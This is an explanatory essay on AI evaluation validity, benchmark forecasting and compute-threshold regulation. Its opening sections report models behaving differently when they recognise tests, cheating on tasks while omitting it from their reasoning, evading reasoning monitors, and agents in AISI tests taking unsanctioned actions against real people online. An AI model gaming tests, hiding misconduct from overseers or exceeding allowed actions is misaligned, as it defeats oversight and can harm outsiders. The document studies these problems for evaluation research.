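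Experiments that directly change a model's awareness of being tested give better evidence of cause and effect. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes one of the clearest, from Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers identified internal features that had become more prominent during alignment training, many of them associated with fake or suspicious content, and suppressed some of them. The model then mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more, which suggests that awareness had been preventing some misbehaviour. But a feature for suspicious content might also make a model wary of a suspicious request from a real user, so suppressing it may remove that wariness as well as awareness of the test.

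Researchers can interpret the result more easily if they train the model to behave differently under test themselves. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to show a harmless marker in its output when it is under test. Adding a line saying that it was being evaluated made the marker more common, and a line saying that this was not an evaluation almost eliminated it. Telling the model that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect. According to the paper, a model in deployment can still be under evaluation, so this statement does not contradict other signs of a test.

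In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied programming models trained to write type hints more often in tests. Type hints are optional notes about the kind of data a program expects. After every detectable mention of a test was removed from one model's reasoning, it still used type hints more in tests, with a gap of 7.0 per cent. In a smaller model, the remaining gap was 65.3 per cent. An evaluator who saw no mention of testing in either model's reasoning would have been wrong to conclude that the test had no influence.

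Researchers can use specially trained models of this kind to check whether a detection method works, but not to estimate how many ordinary models behave differently in tests, because they trained these models to do so. Experiments on ordinary models have a different limit, because they compare one test with another. Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested, or telling it that nobody is evaluating it, doesn't reproduce the users, tools and tasks it will encounter after release.

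Simple arithmetic gives a sense of how much could be at stake. Suppose that a model misbehaves in a share f of runs when it doesn't recognise a test, that it recognises a share a of tests, and that it never misbehaves in those. If awareness is unrelated to the runs in which it would otherwise have misbehaved, then

measured rate of misbehaviour = (1 − a)f

If a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, recognition in 6 per cent of runs lowers the measured rate of misbehaviour to 94 per cent of the true rate, an error that hardly matters. Recognition in 90 per cent of runs lowers it to a tenth of the true rate. These figures assume that the model is equally likely to recognise a test whether or not it would have misbehaved in it. If it instead recognises every test in which it would have misbehaved, recognition in 6 per cent of runs is enough to hide a 5 per cent rate of misbehaviour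 completely.

### These failures don't require intent

A test score can be invalid without any intent to deceive the examiners, although words like "cheating" and "awareness" suggest such intent. AISI uses "cheating" for any action outside a task's scope or against its rules, without necessarily implying deceptive intent. The Berkeley programs got completely invalid scores without any understanding of the tasks.

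Training can produce both behaviours without any plan to deceive. If a flawed check rewards a shortcut during training, the shortcut becomes more likely, just as a good solution would. Models can also pick up remarks about testing from the text they learn to imitate. The study of OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, traced part of the model's awareness of being tested to this source. Such awareness was rare before the developers trained OLMo 3 on example answers written by another AI model, and much more common afterwards. When given a sample of safety prompts, that other model mentioned a possible test in 21 per cent of its answers. A later stage of reinforcement learning raised OLMo 3's awareness further, for reasons the researchers have not established.

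Intent still matters for predicting what a model will do next. A model that misunderstood a rule should improve when the rule is clearer, but one that understood it and broke it anyway may not. AISI's transcripts contain possible cases of both. When AISI asked models about rule-breaking actions, the models often described the actions as allowed, which may reflect a misunderstanding. In other runs, a model considered in writing whether an action would count as cheating and then took it. The two cases are the same for scoring, because neither model solved the task as set.

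### Reviewing transcripts

An evaluator can disqualify cheating runs only after finding them, and asking the model is a poor way to find them. In AISI's tests, models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and described them as wrong less than half the time. Reading the models' written reasoning also misses many cases. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the violation in 40 per cent of cheating cases. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the action in 87 per cent of cases, because it decides for itself when to reason in writing.

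Reviewers therefore have to look at what a model did as well as what it wrote. AISI combines human readers with its AI monitor, but it warns that both may work less well as models improve. Training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can also make the monitor less informative, because the model may learn to keep doing what the monitor penalises while leaving it out of its written reasoning.

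The few cheating runs that reviewers miss can greatly inflate the measured success rate on the hardest tasks, where honest successes are rare. Suppose a model properly solves 2 per cent of these tasks and successfully cheats on another 10 per cent. Reviewers who catch nine out of ten cheating runs will still report a success rate of 3 per cent, which is 1.5 times the true rate.

### Stricter test environments

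Preventing cheating is better than searching for it afterwards, and the Berkeley audit gives some idea of how feasible prevention is. Wang and colleagues had a second AI agent repair the ten benchmarks. The repairs stopped almost all of the original exploits, but when the auditing agent tried again, its success rate had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks, which already kept the agent being tested well separated from the scoring. After three rounds of attack and repair, fewer than 10 per cent of their tasks could be exploited, and none could on WebArena and OSWorld. The other six benchmarks need a new design. A more capable auditor might still find exploits where this one found none.

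Isolating the test environment protects outsiders as well as the test scores. During AISI's tests of 25 to 28 July 2026, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The incident report, quoted in Willison (2026), records 19 such cases on the live internet in 122 attempts at two cybersecurity tasks. According to AISI, the unsanctioned actions failed and caused no harm that it knows of. AISI has since announced security changes to its evaluations and says that work remains.

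A secure environment does not stop a model from recognising a test. In April, AISI reported that an agent confined to its research platform had identified the institute by name, despite initial countermeasures. More believable tasks may help. In the OLMo 3 study, awareness was least common on the benchmark with the most realistic and detailed prompts. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* attributes awareness to the plausibility of the task itself rather than the realism of the scenario around it. If that holds for leading models, an evaluator can strictly isolate an agent and still give it work that someone might want done.

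### Reporting disqualified runs separately

Evaluators will still have some runs that they cannot accept as successes. METR set a good example for handling them by publishing all three estimates. If it had published only the 11.3-hour estimate from its standard method, with its interval of 5 to 40 hours, readers would not have known that another defensible treatment gave 71 hours.

Counts for each task would be even more useful, showing how many runs succeeded within the rules, how many broke them and how many failed. Readers could then treat the cheating runs in whichever way suits their question, and see which tasks have no data left when those runs are excluded. To recover the missing measurement, the evaluator still has to repair the task and run it again.

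Showing how a model's behaviour in tests relates to its behaviour in ordinary use requires evidence from use, which separate reporting does not provide. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, recommends readable reasoning, better access for independent evaluators and stronger safeguards after release. OpenAI's monitoring of its internal use had uncovered incidents, including attempts by the model to conceal misbehaviour. This reassured METR because it suggested that the monitoring would also catch something worse. But METR says it could become more worried if future models produced far fewer incidents, because they might have learned to avoid detection. To tell whether they had, an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a traditional test before release does not provide.

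## Forecasting AI progress from benchmark trends

Next year's best score on a programming benchmark will depend on companies that train and select models to raise it, even if the person forecasting the score has no wish to control anything. This makes the forecast different from predicting an eclipse, which nobody can influence. A forecast of the score may still be accurate, because a company that aims at a number often reaches it. Conclusions about ability drawn from the forecast are more likely to be wrong.

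Trends also break for reasons unrelated to targeting, so Goodhart's law doesn't explain every break. Progress can slow when developers run short of chips or suitable text, or speed up when someone finds a better training method.

### A test that separates targeting from other changes

To tell these causes apart, a forecaster needs two measures of the same ability, one that developers target and one that they don't. Suppose both had been rising by 10 points a year before developers started targeting the first. The table shows what might happen afterwards.

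| What changed | Targeted measure, points a year | Untargeted measure, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Better training method | 20 | 20 |
| Targeting | 20 | 10 |
| Better method and targeting | 25 | 15 |
| Shortage of compute | 5 | 5 |

The effect of targeting is the change in the first rate minus the change in the second. This effect is 10 points a year in the second and third rows, and zero in the others. Economists call this comparison *difference in differences*.

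This comparison works only if the two measures would have kept moving together without the targeting. If they test slightly different abilities, a new method may help one more than the other, and the gap will look like an effect of targeting. If practice for the targeted test also helps with the other one, the comparison understates the effect. A gap also doesn't prove that the extra points are worthless, because the models may have improved at the particular kind of work in the targeted test. The earlier comparison of language models from before and after November 2023 followed similar logic, but used equal practice instead of a second measure.

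### Training loss and compute

The number that developers push hardest is not a benchmark score. It is the *training loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the formula that researchers most often use to forecast it:

L = ε + ζ/p^ι + η/d^κ

Here p is the number of parameters and d is the amount of training text. The *irreducible error* ε is the loss that would remain however large p and d became. Researchers train small models of several sizes, fit the constants to the models' losses and extend the curve to larger models. Compute is about 6pd, so if a developer divides it optimally between parameters and text, the reducible part of the loss falls as a power of compute, with exponent ικ/(ι + κ). If ι and κ are both 0.3, this exponent is 0.15, and ten times as much compute removes 29 per cent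 of the reducible loss.

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues showed that the loss of language models fell predictably as training compute grew over many orders of magnitude, but their advice on how to spend that compute was less reliable. They recommended increasing parameters much faster than training text, and developers who followed them trained models on too little text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate. Later researchers traced the disagreement to differences such as how each team had counted parameters and tuned its small models. The earlier forecast had therefore misled developers even though nobody had gamed anything.

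Lourie and colleagues conclude that tuning matters most. They fitted the formula to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models of up to 268 million. They found no law when they tried only four training configurations at each size, but an accurate one when they tried 256.

Accuracy over one order of magnitude doesn't guarantee accuracy over several. When the researchers repeated the fit on separate samples of 128 runs, the curves agreed near the data, but their estimates of the irreducible error varied wildly. Two invented curves show why this matters. Let x be compute relative to the smallest model:

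- Curve A: 1.0 + 2.0x^(−0.10)
- Curve B: 1.5 + 1.5x^(−0.14)

A and B both start at a loss of 3.0, and at ten times the compute they differ by about 0.002, a difference far too small to notice. At a million times the compute, A predicts a loss of 1.50 and B predicts 1.72.

Training loss is still the best example in AI of a regularity that has held up under heavy optimisation, partly because researchers measure it on text the model has not trained on, and partly because lowering it is the goal of this stage of training. But customers pay for a model's abilities rather than its low loss. Lourie and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that models with the same loss have the same abilities, even when their sizes and designs differ, if they were trained on the same data. Developers who change their data, perhaps to include more mathematics or code, can no longer assume this.

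### From loss to test scores

Forecasting a test score takes a second step. In the best case, a task score y depends on the model's loss x on some reference text through a simple curve:

y = a · e^(cx) + b

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18, or 39 per cent. In the other 28, scores fell as models improved, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied too much to follow or showed no trend.

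Small changes in method could also change the result. Two projects trained models on the same collection of web text and tested them on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. In one project the scores changed direction as loss fell, while in the other they followed a clean curve. The projects differed in details such as model design and the number of answer options. On another task, one training dataset looked better than a second one when the researchers measured loss on web pages, but worse when they measured it on code.

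Nobody had trained these research models to raise the 46 scores, so targeting can't explain the failures. A forecaster who gets a benchmark wrong should therefore consider an ordinary bad fit before suspecting the developers. The 39 per cent comes from one set of experiments and isn't a general success rate for forecasts. Lourie and colleagues expect that better techniques may solve some of the problems. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to make the forecasts, and the network's errors were smaller than those of the usual curves on new training datasets and model families. It can also predict scores on tasks it wasn't trained on, which isn't possible when each task needs its own curve.

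### A few abilities behind many benchmarks

One score may be erratic even if the abilities behind it are improving steadily, which is a reason to look at many scores together. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used the published scores of 77 existing models from 21 families and trained none of their own. Their method has three steps:

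1. Principal component analysis reduces each model's benchmark scores to three numbers, written together as S.
2. Within each family, these numbers rise in proportion to the logarithm of training compute. Families differ in how much ability they get from the same compute.
3. For a harder task, the researchers fit success rate = σ(β·S + α), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1.

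The three numbers accounted for about 97 per cent of the variation in the scores, and the first alone for nearly 80 per cent. The S-shaped curve helps to explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly. Suppose that z starts at −4 and rises by 2 for every tenfold increase in compute. The success rate then rises from 2 per cent to 12, then 50, then 88. Someone who saw only the first two models might think the task was out of reach, although z had been rising at a constant rate.

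Ruan and colleagues fitted most of their curves to 47 weaker models, then used the curves to predict the performance of 30 stronger ones. For tests of agents, they predicted GPT-4's performance accurately using only weaker models. They published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and the predictions were still accurate. This is better evidence than a good fit to past data, because the researchers could no longer adjust the formulas. But four months is a short test, and they stopped collecting models on 1 September, eleven days before OpenAI released its first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

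Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the main one of the three numbers is largely a proxy for model size, and that the method fits peculiarities of the chosen benchmarks as well as real abilities. He built an alternative that allows for measurement error and in which size influences ability and ability influences scores. It predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately.

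Correlations between benchmarks are useful for estimating missing scores. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, even though 76.7 per cent of the possible results are missing. But any flaws in the test scores carry over into a forecast based on them. If developers raise all the input scores by training their agents on the test format, the forecast will predict better performance even though the agents have not improved.

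### Epoch's index

The research organisation Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) is the paper behind its method, which borrows from examination theory. A model of ability θ has an expected score of

σ(a(θ − b))

on a benchmark of difficulty b, where a describes how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. With b at 140 and a at 0.2, models rated 130, 140 and 150 would score 12, 50 and 88 per cent. The fitting procedure estimates every θ, a and b together. Two models need not have taken the same tests, as long as other models connect those tests. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

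According to Epoch AI, the highest value has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without this kind of reasoning improved by 6 points a year. Epoch's table makes it possible to try out some simple forecasts:

| Forecast of the leading value in June 2026 | Rate used, points a year | Forecast | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| From GPT-4 (March 2023) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 3.0 | 136 | 162.5 |
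| From o1-mini (September 2024) and GPT-5 (August 2025) | 14.8 | 162.4 | 162.5 |

The near-perfect second forecast was partly luck, since the 90 per cent interval around the actual value runs from 159.3 to 165.8. The forecasts also use the table's 2026 values, which nobody had at the earlier dates. Still, the same method of drawing a line through two data points missed by 26 points when a new kind of model arrived during the forecast period, and by almost nothing when none did.

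The first forecast may have failed because developers improved their methods, because they trained models harder for the kinds of test in the index, or both. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) comes close to making the comparison needed to find out. It examined the index itself, METR's time horizon, a combined score for mathematics, and WeirdML V2, a programming test that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers have not concentrated their recent training on this unusual set-up.

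The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and checked how well they predicted the next six months, then repeated the test using more and more of the record. For the first three measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best, with no sign of acceleration.

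Targeting would produce this pattern, but there are other possible explanations. The WeirdML data include only about a year of models from before the change, so a real acceleration could have gone unnoticed. Reasoning may also help less when a model has few attempts and no tools. Epoch AI points out that the three accelerating measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where developers have deliberately sought improvement and a computer can check the answers. Progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. The result gives more reason to doubt that the 14 points a year applies to everything than to doubt the gains in programming and mathematics.

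Combining benchmarks gives an index some protection against inflated scores. Suppose preparation inflates scores on 37 benchmarks by independent amounts, with a standard deviation of 6 points. In a simple average, the standard deviation falls to about 1 point. A developer who games a single test also gains little. But if preparation raises all 37 scores by 6 points, the average also rises by 6 points, and adding more benchmarks of the same kind won't help.

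New benchmarks help less than one might expect, because of how the index links them to old ones. Suppose that today's models look 5 points more able than they are because developers have prepared for the old benchmarks. Epoch then adds a test for which nobody has prepared. The models do worse on it than their ratings imply, but the fitting procedure can account for this by rating the new test 5 points harder than it is. If the old benchmarks dominate the fit, the ratings of both current and later models will be 5 points too high. The index would then measure growth accurately until developers began to prepare for the new test as well. Combining benchmarks therefore corrects for accidents and for gaming of individual tests, but it mostly just delays the distortion caused by preparation for a whole type of task.

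### Time horizons

METR's time horizon avoids an arbitrary scale by expressing ability in hours of human work. METR times skilled people on a range of mostly software tasks and has each AI model attempt every task about eight times. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, a curve then relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time:

chance of success = σ(k(log h − log t))

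where t is the human time for a task and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50 per cent, so h is the time horizon.

METR's original study, published in early 2025, put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 50 minutes and found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, the longest horizon nine months later would be about two hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released at that point, had a horizon of about 4.9 hours, according to METR data reported in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The interval around that estimate, 2.7 to 10.4 hours, lies entirely above the forecast. The original study noted that the trend might have accelerated in 2024, which a forecaster who relied only on the long-run average would have missed.

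Other estimates have moved in the same direction. METR (2026) revised its set of tasks that January, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days. AISI, which measures the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete, revised its estimate of the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded the revised trend.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
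|---|---|---|
| Software tasks, 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Software tasks since 2024, original set | 109 days | 10 times |
| Software tasks since 2024, revised set | 89 days | 17 times |
| Cybersecurity tasks, first estimate | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Cybersecurity tasks, revised estimate | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |

At the three software rates, a 5-hour horizon would grow in two years to roughly 54, 520 or 1,470 hours. The last figure is almost three times the second, although the doubling times behind them, 89 and 109 days, differ only because the tasks changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend. It also notes that its new estimate of the doubling time since 2023, 131 days instead of 165, is still within the old estimate's confidence interval.

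The revision provides a rough check for overfitting. If developers had trained recent models to suit the original tasks, adding new tasks should have lowered those models' horizons. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 per cent and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11 per cent, while those of two versions of the much older GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent. The check isn't conclusive, because the two sets of tasks overlap a good deal and METR changed its testing software at the same time. It also can't detect training on short software tasks in general, which would improve results on both sets.

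AISI's trend adds evidence because its tasks differ from METR's. Training models only to do well on METR's tasks would not have produced a similar acceleration in cybersecurity. However, the two fields require many of the same programming skills, and developers train models for both.

In February 2026 METR reported that models had nearly saturated even the revised set of tasks. When a model solves almost everything, the 50 per cent point lies beyond most of the tasks, and its position depends on the assumed shape of the curve. On its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR treats measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the current tasks. The estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied more than twentyfold depending on how cheating was treated. Metavert reports that on 6 October 2026 the page's latest logged update was still from 8 May, so the published trend can't show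 whether the 89-day doubling has continued since then.

### Would an isolated AI improve only at tests?

The most important forecasts are about AI systems that do AI research. If each generation builds a better successor, progress could speed up sharply, and developers might observe most of it through rising scores on their own tests. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that a system working alone in a data centre would get much better at those tests without becoming comparably good at most other things.

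He first observes that models become good at what they practise. He points to companies that build practice environments for AI developers, where an engineer may spend a week fixing a single weakness. If general ability grew with scale alone, this work would be unnecessary. He then argues that for most jobs there is nothing suitable to practise on. The internet is full of advice about running a company but contains hardly any record of the decisions and their results. Programming is an exception because the code online is the work itself.

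Reed argues that even a very clever system couldn't replace the missing practice with simulation, because it couldn't check whether the simulation was right. Some of the information, such as what customers will buy, doesn't exist until people make their choices. He concludes that AI will have to learn most kinds of work through use in the real economy, which takes time. He expects superintelligence to be possible by that slower route, but admits that his claim about missing data is partly a guess.

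Reed cites, as evidence from real use, a finding that software maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that pass the automatic tests. This shows that the score overstates useful work, but not that the trend is false. If a model's score rises from 40 to 80 per cent and maintainers would accept half of the passing solutions both times, useful solutions double from 20 to 40 per cent. They stay at 20 per cent only if the acceptance rate falls to a quarter. A forecaster would therefore need the acceptance rate for several generations of models.

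Tests on less familiar tasks partly support both sides. The lack of acceleration on WeirdML fits Reed's view, but scores still rose, so progress reached at least one set-up that developers had neglected. In July 2026 Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI systems learn from repeated attempts, and reported that they struggled to. That supports Reed's doubt that an isolated system would come out ready to learn any job quickly, although the result covers only one game and the models of that summer, and could soon be out of date.

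The strong correlations between benchmarks are evidence against Reed's first step. If models learned only what they practised, three numbers could hardly account for 97 per cent of the variation across tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. But these tests are all short written tasks with checkable answers, so they provide little evidence about whether ability carries over to running a business or designing a weapon, which is what Reed doubts.

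The argument is weakest for AI research itself. An isolated system can measure its successor's loss on fresh text or time how fast a program runs, and neither measurement is just a proxy for something outside the data centre. The system could make real progress on such problems, though Reed's claim is about other fields. Today's developers also aren't isolated, since millions of people use their models and some of that use supplies the feedback he considers essential.

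Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue more generally that a high score on a static benchmark can't show that a model will adapt to new conditions, because human environments keep changing in ways no model can capture. A static benchmark is a fixed sample of tasks. Low average error on that sample supports predictions about further tasks from the same source, but this guarantee no longer applies if the conditions of use differ.

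This is correct as a statement about guarantees, but scores may still carry information about new conditions. Whether they do depends on what happens when the tasks change. When researchers collected new photographs for ImageNet, every model lost accuracy, but the better models still scored higher. Ruan and colleagues' formulas, fitted to ordinary benchmarks, predicted performance on agent tasks that require many steps. METR's new tasks did not lower the horizons of recent models. These changes were all fairly modest, and none tested a model that has to cope with shifting conditions for months.

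Landgrebe and Smith warn that faults in benchmarks do not confirm their larger thesis, that human-level general AI is impossible, and they accept that models make some progress on tests designed to resist contamination. They also predict that machines would be unable to cope if evaluators kept renewing their tests with material held back from training. The results so far don't support a prediction that strong. Some of their evidence is also out of date. They contrast the first scores on SWE-bench Pro with much higher ones on the older benchmark, and note that harder tasks explain part of the gap. But the best score on SWE-bench Pro soon rose to a similar level. The rise could reflect better programming, preparation for the new benchmark or both, and the score alone doesn't show which.

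Testing Reed's claim and the narrower version of Landgrebe and Smith's would require extending the comparison of targeted and untargeted measures to work that no computer can mark. Outside experts could judge successive models on tasks for which developers had built no practice environments, and compare the rate of improvement with that in programming. They would have to judge several years of releases, including older models, which companies often withdraw. Epoch AI says the main limit on its own analysis is the shortage of benchmarks with such a long record, and it would like to add some from outside programming and mathematics.

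## Laws and safety policies triggered by a measured number

A legal duty stays tied to its number until somebody changes the law, whereas a forecaster who has misread a trend can publish a new forecast. Lawmakers accept this because they have to say in advance which AI models a law covers, and nobody can observe how dangerous a model will be before it exists. They pick a quantity that has risen with capability in the past, set a threshold and attach duties to every model above it. Developers usually try to raise benchmark scores, but a legal threshold gives developers who want to avoid the duties a reason to keep the number down.

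### The European Union's presumption

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models "with systemic risk". These include testing the models, reducing the risks found and reporting serious incidents. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the wording in force since July 2026, a model falls into this category if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

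The drafters knew that compute was a proxy. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page describes it as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". The drafters wanted the Commission to adjust the threshold as algorithms and hardware improved, and to add benchmarks and other indicators.

A provider above the threshold can try to rebut the presumption with evidence that the model's capabilities pose no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The provider then benefits from low test scores, even though high scores help it advertise the same model. A regulator can therefore compare the provider's rebuttal with its advertising.

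The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. It may consider the size and quality of the training data, the number of users, and how autonomously the model works. It advises that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for models that run agents.

Changing the number requires only a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that the Commission drafts itself. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and other experts also favoured a revision. In February 2026, the Commission made reviewing the threshold one of its priorities for the year but gave the criteria for systemic risk a lower priority (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming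 test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although tens of models were about to pass the threshold. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the July 2026 text.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to enforce the duties this number triggers. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

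### Compute and revenue in American state laws

| Law | Compute test | Further test | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | Provider can rebut, Commission can designate | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Fuller duties above $500 million in annual revenue | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million in annual revenue | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

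EU law presumes that a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, but the same model isn't a "frontier model" under California law. California's count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by moving compute from the first stage of training to a later one.

The revenue test, unlike the compute test, is meant to spare small companies the cost of compliance. Revenue is a poor measure of what a model can do, so a well-funded laboratory with no product could train the most capable model in the world and still escape California's fuller duties. The law counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so a large firm cannot avoid those duties by training its models in a subsidiary with no sales.

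### How compute and capability drift apart

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given level of language-modelling performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needed 10²⁵ operations in autumn 2023 would have needed about 7 × 10²³ in spring 2026.

*Distillation*, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a stronger one, can widen this gap. Suppose a company has a 300-billion-parameter model that took 10²⁶ operations to train. It uses the model to write 5 trillion tokens of text, which takes 3 × 10²⁴ operations at about two operations per parameter per token. It then trains a 30-billion-parameter model on that text, which takes another 9 × 10²³. The recital counts both amounts, which total less than 4 × 10²⁴, but doesn't mention the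 10²⁶ operations used to train the first model. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed this by covering models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million.

Compute used to run a model after training doesn't count towards any of these thresholds, though it can greatly increase what the model can do without further training. If a model solves a problem in 20 per cent of attempts and the user can recognise a correct solution, at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed about 89 per cent of the time.

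Ranking models by training compute can even put a more capable model below a weaker one. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, released about half a year earlier. Epoch's explanation was that extra reinforcement learning on a smaller model had become a better use of compute than a larger initial training run. A threshold set between the two models would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed the stronger GPT-5. Epoch expected the reversal to be temporary, because developers would soon scale up reinforcement learning as well.

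These trends are reasons to lower the threshold. But the largest training runs have also grown, so more and more models pass 10²⁵ operations while remaining far from the best available, which is a reason to raise it. The right direction depends on which of two purposes the law has, and no single number can serve both for long. Recital 111 defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That standard rises as the best models improve, so on this reading France and Germany have a case for raising the threshold. If the purpose is to catch every model that could help someone build a weapon, a higher threshold makes the rule worse, because such a model doesn't become safer when a stronger one appears.

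### Drift in technology or deliberate avoidance

All of this drift would happen even without the law, because efficient training saves money. Developers might also avoid the threshold deliberately, by stopping a run just short of it or dividing the work between companies. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible for the new version only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, so such a company might stop at 30 per cent.

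There is no well-documented public case of a developer doing any of these things to stay below a compute threshold. GPT-5 doesn't count, because cheaper progress adequately explains OpenAI's choice. But the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that developers aren't doing this, since companies rarely publish their training compute and the European fines are only a few months old.

Economists look for such behaviour by checking whether cases pile up just below a cut-off. Suppose that without a threshold there would be ten models between 8 and 10 × 10²⁴ operations and ten between 10 and 12 × 10²⁴. If the real counts were 17 and 3, the most likely explanation would be that seven developers had trimmed their runs. Outsiders can't do this check with public estimates, because an error of a factor of two would hide the pattern. Notifications to the regulator don't help either, since only developers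 above the threshold have to send them. But the AI Act requires most providers of smaller general-purpose models to record their training compute and disclose it on request, so the Commission's AI Office could collect the figures and run the test.

### Compute as a first filter

In the best-known critique, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that the thresholds then in use were likely to fail. One of her examples was Falcon 180B, a large open model from 2023 that much smaller models outperformed within about a year. She recommended thresholds that are updated as the field changes and an index that combines compute with other measures of risk. When she wrote the paper, Hooker led research at Cohere, which develops models that such laws could cover.

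Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, accept that compute is a crude proxy. They defend it as an initial filter that picks out models for closer inspection, and argue that it shouldn't by itself decide which safeguards a developer needs. Its main advantage is that it can be used before training, when there is no model to test. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* notes that developers allocate compute before training begins, and says they should notify the AI Office within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold. Compute is also expensive, which makes it harder to hide than a flattering choice of benchmark.

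An invented example shows why the second step matters. Suppose that 20 of 200 models are dangerous, and that a compute threshold picks out 40 models, including 16 of the dangerous ones. If inspectors examine all 40 and exempt the harmless ones, the developers of the 24 harmless models lose only some time. If nobody examines them, those developers must meet the full duties unnecessarily. In both cases the threshold misses four dangerous models. Hooker's examples mostly concern models that a threshold would miss, and calling the threshold a filter doesn't answer that objection. Designation by the Commission might, if it has the staff and information to find such models.

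### Capability thresholds in company policies

Leading developers have also set thresholds in their own safety policies, based on what a model can do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has "High" and "Critical" levels for areas such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, each with its own safeguards. A capability threshold is more directly related to the danger than a compute threshold, but it requires measuring the capability. Developers can't ask novices to build a biological weapon with a model's help, so they use substitutes such as knowledge tests and harmless laboratory problems.

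These substitutes worked well while models failed them, because a model that can't answer basic questions about a pathogen can't guide anyone through growing it. A pass is harder to interpret. Suppose 10 per cent of new models are dangerous and every dangerous model passes a certain test. If only 5 per cent of harmless models pass, a pass raises the probability of danger from 10 to 69 per cent. Once 95 per cent of harmless models pass, a pass raises it only to about 10.5 per cent, so the test barely separates dangerous models from harmless ones, even though nobody has cheated.

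Developers have responded by applying safeguards before they know whether a model needs them. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under a stricter level of protection, called ASL-3. It had not established that the model had reached the relevant threshold, but said it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models. Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

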